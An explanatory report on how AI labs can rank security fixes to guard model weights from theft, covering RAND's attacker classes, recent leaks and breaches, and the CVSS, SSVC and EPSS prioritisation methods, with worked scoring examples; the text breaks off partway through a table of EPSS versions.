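# How AI labs can rank security fixes to protect model weights from theft

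## Why model weights are a target and why fixes must be ranked

Vulnerability prioritisation is the practice of deciding which security weaknesses to fix first when an organisation cannot fix them all at once. Most large companies do some version of it. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have a particular reason to do it well because an intruder who gets far enough into their networks could steal the model itself. Public methods for ranking fixes include scores for how severe a flaw is, forecasts of which flaws attackers will use, lists of flaws they have already used, and security levels based on the kind of attacker a company wants to keep out. Specialists built the first three for organisations in general, and it is unclear how well they work for protecting a model from attackers that may include governments.

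### What a thief gets

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, using huge amounts of data, until the model does its tasks well. The finished numbers, called model weights, encode the model's abilities and are stored on disk as files. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, estimated that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes and expected them to grow.

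Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or roughly 750 words. Those figures date from 2024, and training runs have grown a great deal since. Someone who copies the weights avoids paying for the research, data collection and computing used to make them, but still needs computers to run the model and needs to know its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

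*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up study, describes the result of stealing a model's weights as "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can run the model and fine-tune it, or train it a little further for their own purposes, without doing any research. A lab that serves its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy running in somebody else's data centre.

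The lab also cannot get the stolen copy back. A company can make a stolen password worthless by changing it, but a lab has no equivalent way to disable stolen weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the lab may not notice the theft, and each further copy costs almost nothing. If the thief publishes the weights, the loss is permanent. RAND observes that once a model is publicly available, there is no value left in securing particular copies of it.

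A lab's other secrets include its training data, its source code and the research ideas behind its models. RAND gave two reasons for putting the weights ahead of these. The risk is greater because the weights combine all the costly inputs, and a lab has a fair chance of guarding them. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many staff need to know it to do their jobs. Much training data comes from public sources. Weights take up a lot of storage, so a large transfer is easier to spot or block. Most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file, so a lab can give them a narrow interface that resists copying. But paying customers expect the model to be online at all times, which limits how far a lab can isolate the machines that hold the weights.

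Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some research ideas are, in certain respects, more valuable to a rival than any single model, because a better training method improves every model the rival builds afterwards. But an idea is only useful to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to act on it, whereas a much wider range of thieves could use a weight file. A thief with access to the weights can also learn some of the ideas that went into them. The case for protecting the weights first therefore still holds, though it rests more on a judgement about what a lab can practically defend than on proof that nothing else matters as much.

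### Leaks and thefts so far

In 2024, RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, of a leading model leaking irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both companies have also deliberately published the weights of other models, so the two leaks are weak evidence of how well a lab that keeps its weights closed would withstand a determined thief.

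No confirmed theft of a frontier lab's own weights appears to be on the public record as of early December 2026. The nearest case is Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers and was breached twice in October 2026. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that intruders in the first breach used internal company credentials to get into customer accounts, and that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of them. Fireworks has not said whose models these were. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators attributed this breach to a well-known criminal group seeking money. In the second breach, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider, reached Fireworks' development machines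 from there and ran their own workload on them.

Criminals also have easier ways to profit from AI than stealing terabytes of model weights. Greig describes a wave of thieves hijacking companies' paid access to models and reselling it, which Google's security researchers call "LLMjacking". Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a single day.

Rival developers can imitate a model without taking its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a large number of questions. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six AI firms based in China had run large campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok this way, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Although distillation leaves the weights in the lab, the campaigns are good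 evidence that well-funded organisations want these models' capabilities and will go to some trouble to get them without permission.

The absence of a confirmed theft probably shouldn't reassure labs much. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a rival's weights would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

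### The vocabulary of flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should prevent, such as reading a file without permission. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses the flaw. A patch is the maker's fix, which protects a machine only after someone installs it.

When a flaw becomes public, it normally gets a numbered entry in a shared catalogue. People call the entry, and loosely the flaw itself, a CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The catalogue lets a software maker, a government agency and a company's security team be sure they mean the same flaw.

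A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the product's maker has a fix or even knows of it, so the maker has had zero days to respond. An n-day is a flaw that has been public for some number of days, *n*, and that some systems have not yet patched. A zero-day can become an n-day. Suppose an intelligence service secretly uses a flaw in a remote-login program for a year. Defenders cannot rank the flaw during that year because it is on no list of known flaws. Then a researcher finds it, the maker issues a patch, and the flaw gets a CVE number. It is now an n-day for every company that has not installed the patch, and many more attackers know about it.

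Methods that rank CVEs therefore help a lab decide which publicly known flaws, or n-days, to fix first. They don't help against a flaw that only the attacker has found, or against the bribery of an employee, which is one of the 38 routes to the weights that RAND catalogued.

### Five classes of attacker

Which weaknesses matter depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time and money behind a single operation.

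| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; the insider has access instead | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
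| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The numbers are rough ceilings. RAND drew up the classes in consultation with experts and describes them as thresholds along a continuum. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it, so a state capable of an exotic attack can also send a fraudulent email, and presumably will if that is enough to steal the weights.

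The classes describe operations, so the same attacker can appear in more than one. A skilled criminal group's operation counts as OC2 when it attacks targets across the internet indiscriminately to see which attacks work, and as OC3 when it spends months on one chosen target. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones. A lab worried about governments therefore has to judge how badly a government wants its weights as well as how capable that government is.

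OC3 is unusual because it combines professional criminal gangs with lone employees, who have far less money and skill but may already have inside access. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

The budgets can also mislead, because they cover only the specific operation and leave out whatever the attacker built earlier. An agency that already has its tools, its legal cover and a tap on the communications network can do a lot with ten million dollars.

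### More flaws than anyone can fix

According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the public catalogue of security flaws held more than 318,000 entries, known as CVEs, in mid-2026. Empirical is the firm behind EPSS, a system that forecasts which of these flaws attackers will exploit, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that companies need help choosing what to fix. Still, the arithmetic is hard to dispute. A common rule of thumb is to fix every flaw with a severity score of 7.0 or more out of 10. Empirical estimates that this can cover more than half of all published CVEs, or over 159,000, and that attackers will only ever use a small fraction of them.

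No company runs all the software in the catalogue, so each one deals only with the flaws in its own systems, though the same flaw is often repeated across hundreds of machines. For each repair, staff have to find the affected machines, check that the patch breaks nothing, and sometimes restart a service that customers are using. New flaws arrive while they work. A team that can close 100 flaws a month needs ten months to clear a backlog of 1,000 if nothing is added, and if 100 new flaws arrive every month, the backlog never shrinks. What the team achieves then depends mostly on which flaws it fixes first.

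Researchers judge a ranking method by two numbers. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the method selects for fixing. Efficiency is the share of the selected flaws that attackers do in fact exploit:

- coverage = exploited flaws selected ÷ all exploited flaws
- efficiency = exploited flaws selected ÷ all flaws selected

Take the team with 1,000 open flaws, and suppose that attackers will exploit 50 of them. The team fixes 100, and 30 of those turn out to be among the 50. Its coverage is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Its efficiency is 30 out of 100, or 30%. Whether that is a good result depends on what else the team might have done:

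| Approach | Flaws fixed | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 5% |
| Pick 100 at random | 100 | 5 on average | 10% | 5% |
| The team's ranking | 100 | 30 | 60% | 30% |
| Perfect foresight | 100 | 50 | 100% | 50% |

The ranking does six times better than chance on both measures for the same amount of work, but it still leaves 20 flaws open that attackers will use. Raising coverage usually lowers efficiency, and vice versa. A cautious rule that selected 500 flaws and caught 45 of the 50 would raise coverage to 90% but cut efficiency to 9%. At 100 fixes a month, the team would need five months to finish, and attackers could use the remaining flaws in the meantime. A team that fixed only one flaw, and picked one that attackers will use, would score 100% for efficiency and 2% for coverage.

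Both measures have two weaknesses for a lab guarding model weights. They count every flaw equally, so a flaw in the server that stores the weights counts no more than one in the system that books meeting rooms. They also depend on somebody having noticed the exploitation, and spies are more likely than criminals to go unnoticed.

### Patching and building

In security, "hardening" means any change that makes a system harder to break into. It can be installing a patch, which may take an afternoon, or moving the weights onto machines with no direct link to the office network, which may take a year. A lab has to choose among jobs of both kinds, and its staff can easily switch from discussing one kind to the other without noticing that the question has changed.

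Choosing which known flaw to patch first means ranking a long list of similar items. Each flaw has a CVE number, and defenders record which ones attackers have used. A method can predict which flaws attackers will exploit, and researchers can later check those predictions against the records to calculate the method's coverage and efficiency.

Labs have no such scorecard for deciding which protective measure to build first. The candidates are few, expensive and unlike each other, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights or physically limiting how fast data can leave a server. One measure may block many routes at once, including routes that involve no software flaw. In one of the Fireworks breaches, the intruders came in through company credentials, and in the other they came in through a supplier. Neither published account mentions an unpatched flaw at Fireworks, so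 even a perfect ranking of the company's CVEs might not have helped stop them.

The two decisions affect each other. If the machines that hold the weights have no connection to the office network, a flaw in the office email system becomes less urgent. Decisions about patches can draw on years of records of what attackers have exploited, whereas decisions about protective measures depend mostly on expert judgement. RAND's study, the basis for much of what this report says about protective measures, relies largely on interviews with 32 people.

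## Severity scores and decision trees

The most common way to rank known flaws is by how much harm each could do. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a description of a flaw into a number from 0 to 10, and many databases and security scanners show that number beside the CVE. In 2003, a US government advisory council asked experts from industry and universities to design the system as a shared scale of severity. FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security incident teams, has maintained it since 2005. FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023, but version 3.1, from 2019, is still in wide use.

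### From a description to a number

An analyst scores a flaw by choosing a value for each of eight properties, called base metrics. In the specification for version 3.1, FIRST attaches a numerical weight to most of the values:

| Base metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
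| Attack Complexity | Whether the attack works at will or depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (Low 0.68 and High 0.50 if Scope is Changed) |
| User Interaction | Whether another person has to do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the harm crosses a security boundary, for example from a virtual machine to its host | Unchanged or Changed, which selects the formula |
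| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (three metrics) | How much the attacker can read, alter or put out of service | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

When Scope is Unchanged, the calculation has four steps:

- Impact sub-score (ISS) = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)
- Impact = 6.42 × ISS
- Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction
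- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

When Scope is Changed, Impact is 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵, and the formula multiplies the sum of Impact and Exploitability by 1.08 before applying the cap. A flaw with no impact scores 0 whether or not Scope is Changed.

CVE-2016-1645 is a real example. It is a flaw in the way Google's Chrome browser handled a certain kind of image inside a PDF, and a doctored file could let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, give FIRST's official values for it. The attacker can be anywhere on the network, needs no special conditions and no prior access, but does need the victim to open something. Scope is Unchanged and all three impacts are High. The sum is then:

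- ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.9148
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835
- Base score = 5.873 + 2.835 = 8.708, which rounds up to 8.8

FIRST also sorts scores into bands: Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0). The Chrome flaw falls in the High band. If the attack had worked without any action by the victim, it would have scored 9.8 and been rated Critical.

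The CVSS specification doesn't explain why the constants are 6.42 and 8.22, or why one term has an exponent of 15. The committee that maintains CVSS, known as the CVSS Special Interest Group (SIG), labelled each of a set of real flaws with the severity its members thought right. Hired mathematicians then looked for a formula that would reproduce the labels and extend them to all 2,592 possible combinations of values.

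*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) tested how well the formula reflects its maintainers' views. Twelve committee members compared the 66 combinations that account for 90% of published flaws, and a voting procedure merged their answers into one ranking. The official scores differed from scores that fitted this ranking perfectly by 0.13 points on average and by no more than 0.40. The formula therefore summarises its maintainers' views well, but the test couldn't show whether they are right about which flaws do the most damage.

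### Adjusting the score

A CVSS base score is the same for every organisation, but an organisation can adjust it to its own situation with two optional groups of metrics.

In version 3.1, the first group, the temporal metrics, covers whether exploit code exists, whether the maker has issued a fix, and how well confirmed the flaw is. Each metric multiplies the score by a number between 0.91 and 1. With an official patch and no known exploit code, the Chrome flaw's score would drop from 8.8 to 7.7 (8.8 × 0.91 × 0.95, rounded up to one decimal place). Together, the three multipliers can lower a score by at most about a fifth.

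The environmental metrics are more useful to a lab because they account for the value of the system. An analyst can change any base metric to reflect local defences, and can rate how much the organisation depends on a machine's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A High rating multiplies the matching impact weight by 1.5, and a Low rating by 0.5.

A flaw that lets anyone on the network read all of a server's files but not alter them has a base score of 7.5. On a server that stores model weights, a High requirement for confidentiality raises the score to 9.3. The CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives the example of a computer that runs the menu screen in a cafeteria. A Low requirement there cuts the score to 5.7. The adjustment helps labs because stealing weights is purely a loss of confidentiality. Without the adjustment,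 this flaw would rank well below one that also let the attacker alter files and crash the server, which scores 9.8.

But the formula caps the impact, so a High requirement doesn't raise the score of a flaw whose three impacts are already High. The Chrome flaw scores 8.8 on the laptop of an engineer who can reach the weights, even if the lab gives that laptop High requirements. To make the laptop's score stand out, the lab has to lower the requirements for its less important machines. The same flaw scores 6.9 on the cafeteria computer if the requirements for all three properties are Low.

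In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) the metrics are somewhat different:

- Attack Complexity now covers only defences that the attacker must defeat. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that arise by themselves, such as the need to hit a brief moment when the system is vulnerable.
- User Interaction distinguishes passive acts, such as viewing a web page, from active ones, such as dismissing a warning.
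- Scope is gone. Analysts rate the harm to the flawed system and the harm to other systems separately.
- Threat metrics replace the temporal ones, and only exploit maturity remains. FIRST dropped the discount for an available fix, which was little help to a team deciding which patches to install first.
- Supplemental metrics, such as whether an attack could spread automatically, add information without changing the score.

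Version 4.0 also replaced the equations with a lookup table based on expert comparisons. It introduced labels that show which metrics a score includes. CVSS-B means base metrics alone, with a T added for threat metrics and an E for environmental metrics.

The CVSS SIG gives an example in which adjustments lower a flaw's score under version 4.0 from 9.3 to 0.1. Putting the machine behind a firewall brings the score to 8.7. Adding an intrusion prevention system, limiting when the machine is available and tightening privileges brings it to 6.4, assuming the only public exploit is a demonstration. A longer list of defences and no reported exploit bring it to 0.1. Such adjustments could avoid a great deal of needless patching if the defences work, but if they don't, a busy team will have removed flaws from its backlog without reducing the risk. The committee therefore recommends checking each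 defence before lowering a score because of it.

There is little evidence on how often organisations make these adjustments. Of the 196 CVSS users in the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 55% used at least one of the optional scores at work, while 70% wanted to. The survey ran in the winter of 2020–21 and relied on volunteers, who may well be more interested in CVSS than most users. The results also don't show what share of flaws they adjusted. The CVSS SIG calls the use of environmental metrics without threat metrics "rare" but gives no figure. Software makers and public databases typically provide only the base score, so a team that doesn't adjust it ranks flaws by the base score alone.

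### Evaluators who disagree

The formula always gives the same score for the same inputs, but the people who choose the inputs are less consistent. The survey by Wunder and colleagues is the best available measure of this inconsistency. The researchers first asked experienced analysts which metrics caused disagreement, then picked eight published security issues likely to provoke it. Each participant received short descriptions of four issues and scored them with version 3.1.

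About 70% of participants chose Network as the attack vector for the Chrome flaw, and 30% chose Local. One reason for the split is that the malicious file arrives over the network but does its damage on the victim's own machine. For a similar flaw in Adobe's PDF reader, about 60% chose Local, the official answer, and 40% chose Network. Agreement on Scope was worse, and close to what chance would produce. For each of the five flaws on which the researchers examined it, roughly 60% chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed.

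Putting these choices through the formula gives four possible scores for the Chrome flaw:

| | Scope Unchanged | Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 8.8 (High) | 9.6 (Critical) |
| Local | 7.8 (High) | 8.6 (High) |

A company that fixes every flaw scored 7.0 or higher would patch this one in all four cases. If a company gives Critical flaws a shorter deadline, the deadline for this one would depend on who had scored it.

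Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same issues again, mixed in with two they hadn't seen. 68% of them put at least one of the repeated issues in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. Participants who used the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

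The study probably overstates how much scores vary in everyday work. The researchers chose difficult cases, and the participants worked alone from short descriptions, whereas 55% said colleagues always or often reviewed their scores at work. Two of the eight issues were also missing precautions rather than flaws an attacker could exploit directly. That doesn't explain why ratings changed over time, because almost the same share changed for the real vulnerabilities (42%) as for the missing precautions (44%). A difference of a few tenths of a point between two flaws is therefore a poor reason to fix one before the other.

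### Who assigns the scores now

The organisation that issues a CVE number, often the maker of the affected product, can attach its own score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and for years its analysts aimed to score all of them, and usually did, even when the issuer had already provided a score. The two scores sometimes differed for the same reasons as the survey participants' scores. In NVD audit records for CVE-2024-45335, for example, the issuer rated the attack vector as Adjacent, and the NVD analyst changed it to Local because the flaw lay in how a component read a file.

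NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that it would no longer try to analyse every CVE or routinely add its own score where the issuer had given one. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. NIST's analysts processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. They now concentrate on flaws that could do widespread harm. Other CVEs stay in the database with the label "Lowest Priority", and NIST has moved most of the older backlog to "Not Scheduled". Anyone can email NIST to request a score or an analysis, which it will provide as resources allow.

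More of the scores a lab sees will therefore come only from the company that sold it the product. That company usually knows the flaw best, and FIRST always expected makers to do most of the scoring. But it also has customers to reassure, and an 8.1 from one maker may not mean quite the same as an 8.1 from another. Some flaws will have no score for a while. NIST's priorities could also leave gaps where a lab most needs help, because a program that few organisations use poses little risk to the country but may run on the machines that hold the weights.

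### Severity is not risk

FIRST states in its *User Guide* (2019) that CVSS measures severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". Severity is how bad an attack could be under reasonable worst-case assumptions. Risk also depends on how likely the attack is and what the organisation stands to lose. A software maker can judge severity from the flaw itself, but it doesn't know where each customer has installed the product or what else is on the machine. The base score leaves out those details so that one number can serve everybody. It also leaves out news of attacks, so it stays static and doesn't need constant revision.

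People use CVSS to rank risks anyway. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 59% of participants said their organisations used it to set priorities. Rules can encourage this. FIRST notes that the payment card industry requires merchants to show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more.

There are good reasons to use base scores. A score takes a median of five minutes to produce and can be ready on the day a flaw becomes public, before anyone has had time to observe an attack. It also stays stable from day to day. The metric values are published with it, so a reader who doubts the score can see which judgement produced it. Most importantly for a lab, it accounts for the consequences of an attack. A method based only on likelihood could rank a minor flaw that is often exploited above a rarely exploited one that exposes everything on a server.

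The first objection to ranking fixes by CVSS base score is that the score barely accounts for the likelihood of exploitation. The CVSS SIG itself estimates that only three to five percent of CVEs have known exploits, yet a base score in version 4.0 assumes that the attacker has a working one. Version 3.1 also maps 2,592 combinations of metric values to only 101 possible scores, so ties are unavoidable, and they cluster at a few scores such as 9.8.

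Another problem for labs is that CVSS gives a higher score to flaws that more people could exploit. FIRST justifies the Attack Vector weights on the grounds that far more attackers can reach a machine over the internet than can touch it. A flaw that exposes all of a server's files scores 7.5 if an attacker can use it over the network, but only 4.6 if the attacker must be in the room. That makes sense for a typical company, but a lab worried about a state with human agents and a large budget has less reason to care how many other people could carry out the attack. If the lab fixed only flaws scoring above 7.0, it would leave the version that requires physical access open.

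The second is that scores apply to one flaw at a time, while an intruder may need several to get from the internet to the weights. In an example from FIRST, one flaw gives a remote attacker a limited foothold and scores 6.3, and another lets someone with a foothold take over the machine and scores 7.8. Together they score 8.8. FIRST allows analysts to publish a combined score, but they have to notice that the flaws can be used together. If they don't, a company that fixes only flaws scoring 7.0 or more will leave open the one that lets the attacker in.

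### SSVC: a decision instead of a score

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. An analyst answers a short series of questions about a flaw, and the answers lead to an instruction. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed SSVC in 2019. One of them, Jonathan Spring, had criticised the CVSS formula as unjustified in 2018 and later worked with Mell on the test that partly vindicated the formula.

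CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has its own version for public bodies and critical infrastructure. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, describe its four decision points:

| Decision point | What the analyst decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Whether there is evidence of attacks or a public method | None, public proof of concept, active |
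| Automatable | Whether an attacker could automate the steps up to and including exploitation | No, yes |
| Technical impact | How much control or information the attacker gains | Partial, total |
| Mission and well-being | How much the organisation's work and people's welfare depend on the system | Low, medium, high |

The last answer combines how essential the system is to the organisation's work with the effect on the public. If the system is essential, the answer is high whatever the effect on the public.

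The tree has four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal update schedule. "Track*" means the same schedule with closer monitoring. "Attend" means telling supervisors and fixing it sooner than usual. "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

If nobody has published an exploit for the Chrome flaw, the first answer is none. The attack isn't automatable, because a person has to open the file. Technical impact is total, if one follows the High ratings in CVSS. For the laptop of an engineer who can reach the weights, the last answer is high, because the lab considers the laptop essential. With these answers, CISA's tree gives Track*. The outcome changes to Attend if a researcher publishes a working demonstration, and to Act if attackers start using the flaw. The base score is 8.8 in all three cases. On the cafeteria computer, where the last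 answer is low, the outcome is Track even during active attacks.

The importance of the system therefore counts for much more than it does in a base score. CISA's tree has no separate question about exposure (how easily an attacker can reach the system). *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) describes separate trees for software makers, organisations that run systems and bodies that coordinate warnings. The tree for organisations that run systems includes both exposure and the effect on the business. It suits a lab better than CISA's because it can distinguish a public web server from a machine with no link to the internet, even when both have the same flaw.

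SSVC takes more work than reading a number off a scanner, because somebody has to know what each machine does and keep that record up to date. CISA's tree also sorts 36 combinations of answers into only four outcomes, so a lab with 200 flaws marked Attend still has to decide which to fix first. Simpler questions may reduce disagreement without ending it, since users couldn't agree on Scope in CVSS even though it has only two possible answers. The answer about exploitation can also be wrong without anyone making a mistake, because an attack that nobody has detected is recorded as no exploitation.

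## Exploit prediction and lists of exploited flaws

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each CVE in the next 30 days, a likelihood that CVSS base scores mostly leave out. FIRST publishes these estimates daily for free. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used, which US civilian agencies have to fix by a deadline.

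### A forecast from sixteen facts

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) presents a formula for estimating the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within twelve months of its disclosure. A security team could run this first version of EPSS in a spreadsheet, which makes the method easy to follow. Later versions are too large to work through by hand.

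Jacobs and Roytman, in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, a conference talk with the same title, listed the 16 facts the formula uses and the weight of each. Seven of them record whether the product comes from a particular vendor, such as Microsoft or Apple. Six record whether the flaw's description mentions a particular idea, such as "remote" or "code execution". Two record whether anyone has published exploit code, one for demonstrations and one for ready-made attack tools. The last is the number of references, such as advisories, in the catalogue entry. The calculation has two steps:

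- log-odds = −6.18 + the weights of the facts that apply + 1.01 × ln(references + 1)
- probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Take an invented flaw that lets a remote attacker run code and has five references. "Code execution" adds 0.57, "remote" adds 0.23 and the references add 1.81. The rest depends on who made the product and what exploit code is public:

| Vendor and published exploit code | Log-odds | Probability of exploitation within a year |
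|---|---|---|
| Google, none | −4.46 | 1.1% |
| Microsoft, none | −1.13 | 24% |
| Microsoft, a demonstration | 0.37 | 59% |
| Microsoft, a demonstration and a ready-made tool | 2.37 | 91% |

The large gap between the vendors comes from the data. In a sample of about 25,000 flaws, there was evidence that attackers had exploited 21.2% of Microsoft's and 0.8% of Google's, and the prediction model's weights reproduce that pattern. A flaw in a product that attackers have rarely exploited therefore starts with a low score, however much damage it could do.

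Even this simple formula saved a lot of work in its makers' test. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more took 2,773 fixes and covered 63% of the exploited flaws. The formula reached the same coverage with 1,091 fixes.

### What goes into the later models

In 2020 Jacobs and Romanosky started a special interest group at FIRST to develop EPSS further. Its members found a one-year forecast impractical because they planned their patching about a month ahead, so version 2 shortened the period to 30 days. It also replaced the spreadsheet with a machine-learning model that FIRST runs centrally. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, describe version 3 in detail. It had 1,477 inputs for each CVE:

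| Kind of input | Number | What the inputs record |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1,096 | Whose products have the flaw |
| Type of weakness | 188 | The class of error, such as a buffer overflow |
| Description | 147 | Terms such as "remote attacker" or "denial of service" |
| References | 17 | How many references the entry has, and of what kinds |
| CVSS metrics | 15 | The base metric values, such as Network or Local |
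| Security-testing tools | 4 | Whether each of four tools can check for the flaw |
| Exploit code | 3 | Whether code is available on Exploit-DB, GitHub or Metasploit |
| Public lists | 3 | Whether the flaw is on KEV or on lists from Google and Trend Micro |
| Social media | 3 | Twitter posts about the flaw in the past 7, 30 and 90 days |
| Age | 1 | Days since publication |

As a group, the exploit-code inputs influenced the score most. The most influential single input was the number of references, perhaps because many attackers know about flaws that are widely written about.

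The model learns which inputs go with attacks from a record of past attacks. For version 3, Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise supplied this record. They run worldwide networks of sensors, some of which are honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attackers. Most of the sensors compare what they observe with signatures, which are patterns typical of known attacks. A CVE is recorded as exploited on any day when a signature for it matches at least once. Failed attempts count, even those against machines that don't have the flaw.

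Between July 2016 and December 2022, the suppliers made 6.4 million records of exploit activity, each covering one CVE on one day. The records cover 12,243 CVEs, or 6.4% of all those published. They don't show whether the activity came from criminals or from researchers testing an exploit. Jacobs and colleagues believe that researchers account for little of it, but have no reliable way to measure their share.

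The model consists of decision trees. Each tree sorts flaws by a series of questions, such as whether exploit code is on GitHub, and assigns a number at the end of each path. The software builds one tree, measures the errors in its predictions, builds another to reduce them, and repeats. Version 3 went through 65 rounds. This technique, called gradient boosting, can account for combinations of factors that the 2019 formula couldn't, for example if published code matters more for one vendor's products than for another's.

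Jacobs and colleagues trained the model on data from November 2021 to October 2022. They used it to score every CVE as of 1 December 2022 and compared the scores with the attacks the sensors recorded over the next 30 days.

### Reading the score

FIRST publishes both the probability for each CVE and a percentile, which is the share of other CVEs with a lower score. GitHub (2024), which shows both numbers in its database of flaws, gives the example of a flaw with a probability of 90.534% at the 95th percentile. The two numbers are usually much further apart, because most flaws have a very low probability. In the December 2022 test, a probability of 8.8% was enough to put a flaw in the top 7.3% of all CVEs, at about the 93rd percentile. A manager who mistook that percentile for a probability would greatly overestimate the chance of an attack.

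The probabilities also need to be calibrated. If the model gives 100 flaws a probability of 10% each, attackers should go on to exploit about ten of them. Jacobs and colleagues grouped flaws by predicted probability and found that the observed rates followed the predictions closely. This is better evidence than the Brier score they also reported, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Their score was 0.0162, where 0 is perfect, but even a crude forecast scores close to 0 when exploitation is rare. The sensors recorded attacks on almost 8,000 of 192,000 CVEs that month, so a forecaster who gave every flaw the same 4% would have scored about 0.04.

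A new version of EPSS can change a flaw's score in a day. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613* shows one flaw's probability rising from 0.09% to 0.69% on 15 June 2026, the day version 5 came out. The new model is the likely cause. Both numbers are low, but a team that fixes everything above a set probability may have a different amount of work after each release.

### Five versions and their makers' measurements

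| Version | Daily scores began | What changed | Makers' accuracy measure | Date of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | Formula with 16 inputs | 0.300 | December 2022 |
| 2 | Early 2022 | Gradient boosting, 1,164 inputs, 30-day forecast | 0.429 | December 2022 |
| 3 | March 2023 | 1,477 inputs and more sources of attack records | 0.779 | December 2022 |
| 4 | March 2025 | Attack records now include malware and detections on individual computers | 0.514 | May 2026 |
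| 5 | June 2026 | Better tuning, calibration and detection of exploit code | 0.633 | May 2026 |

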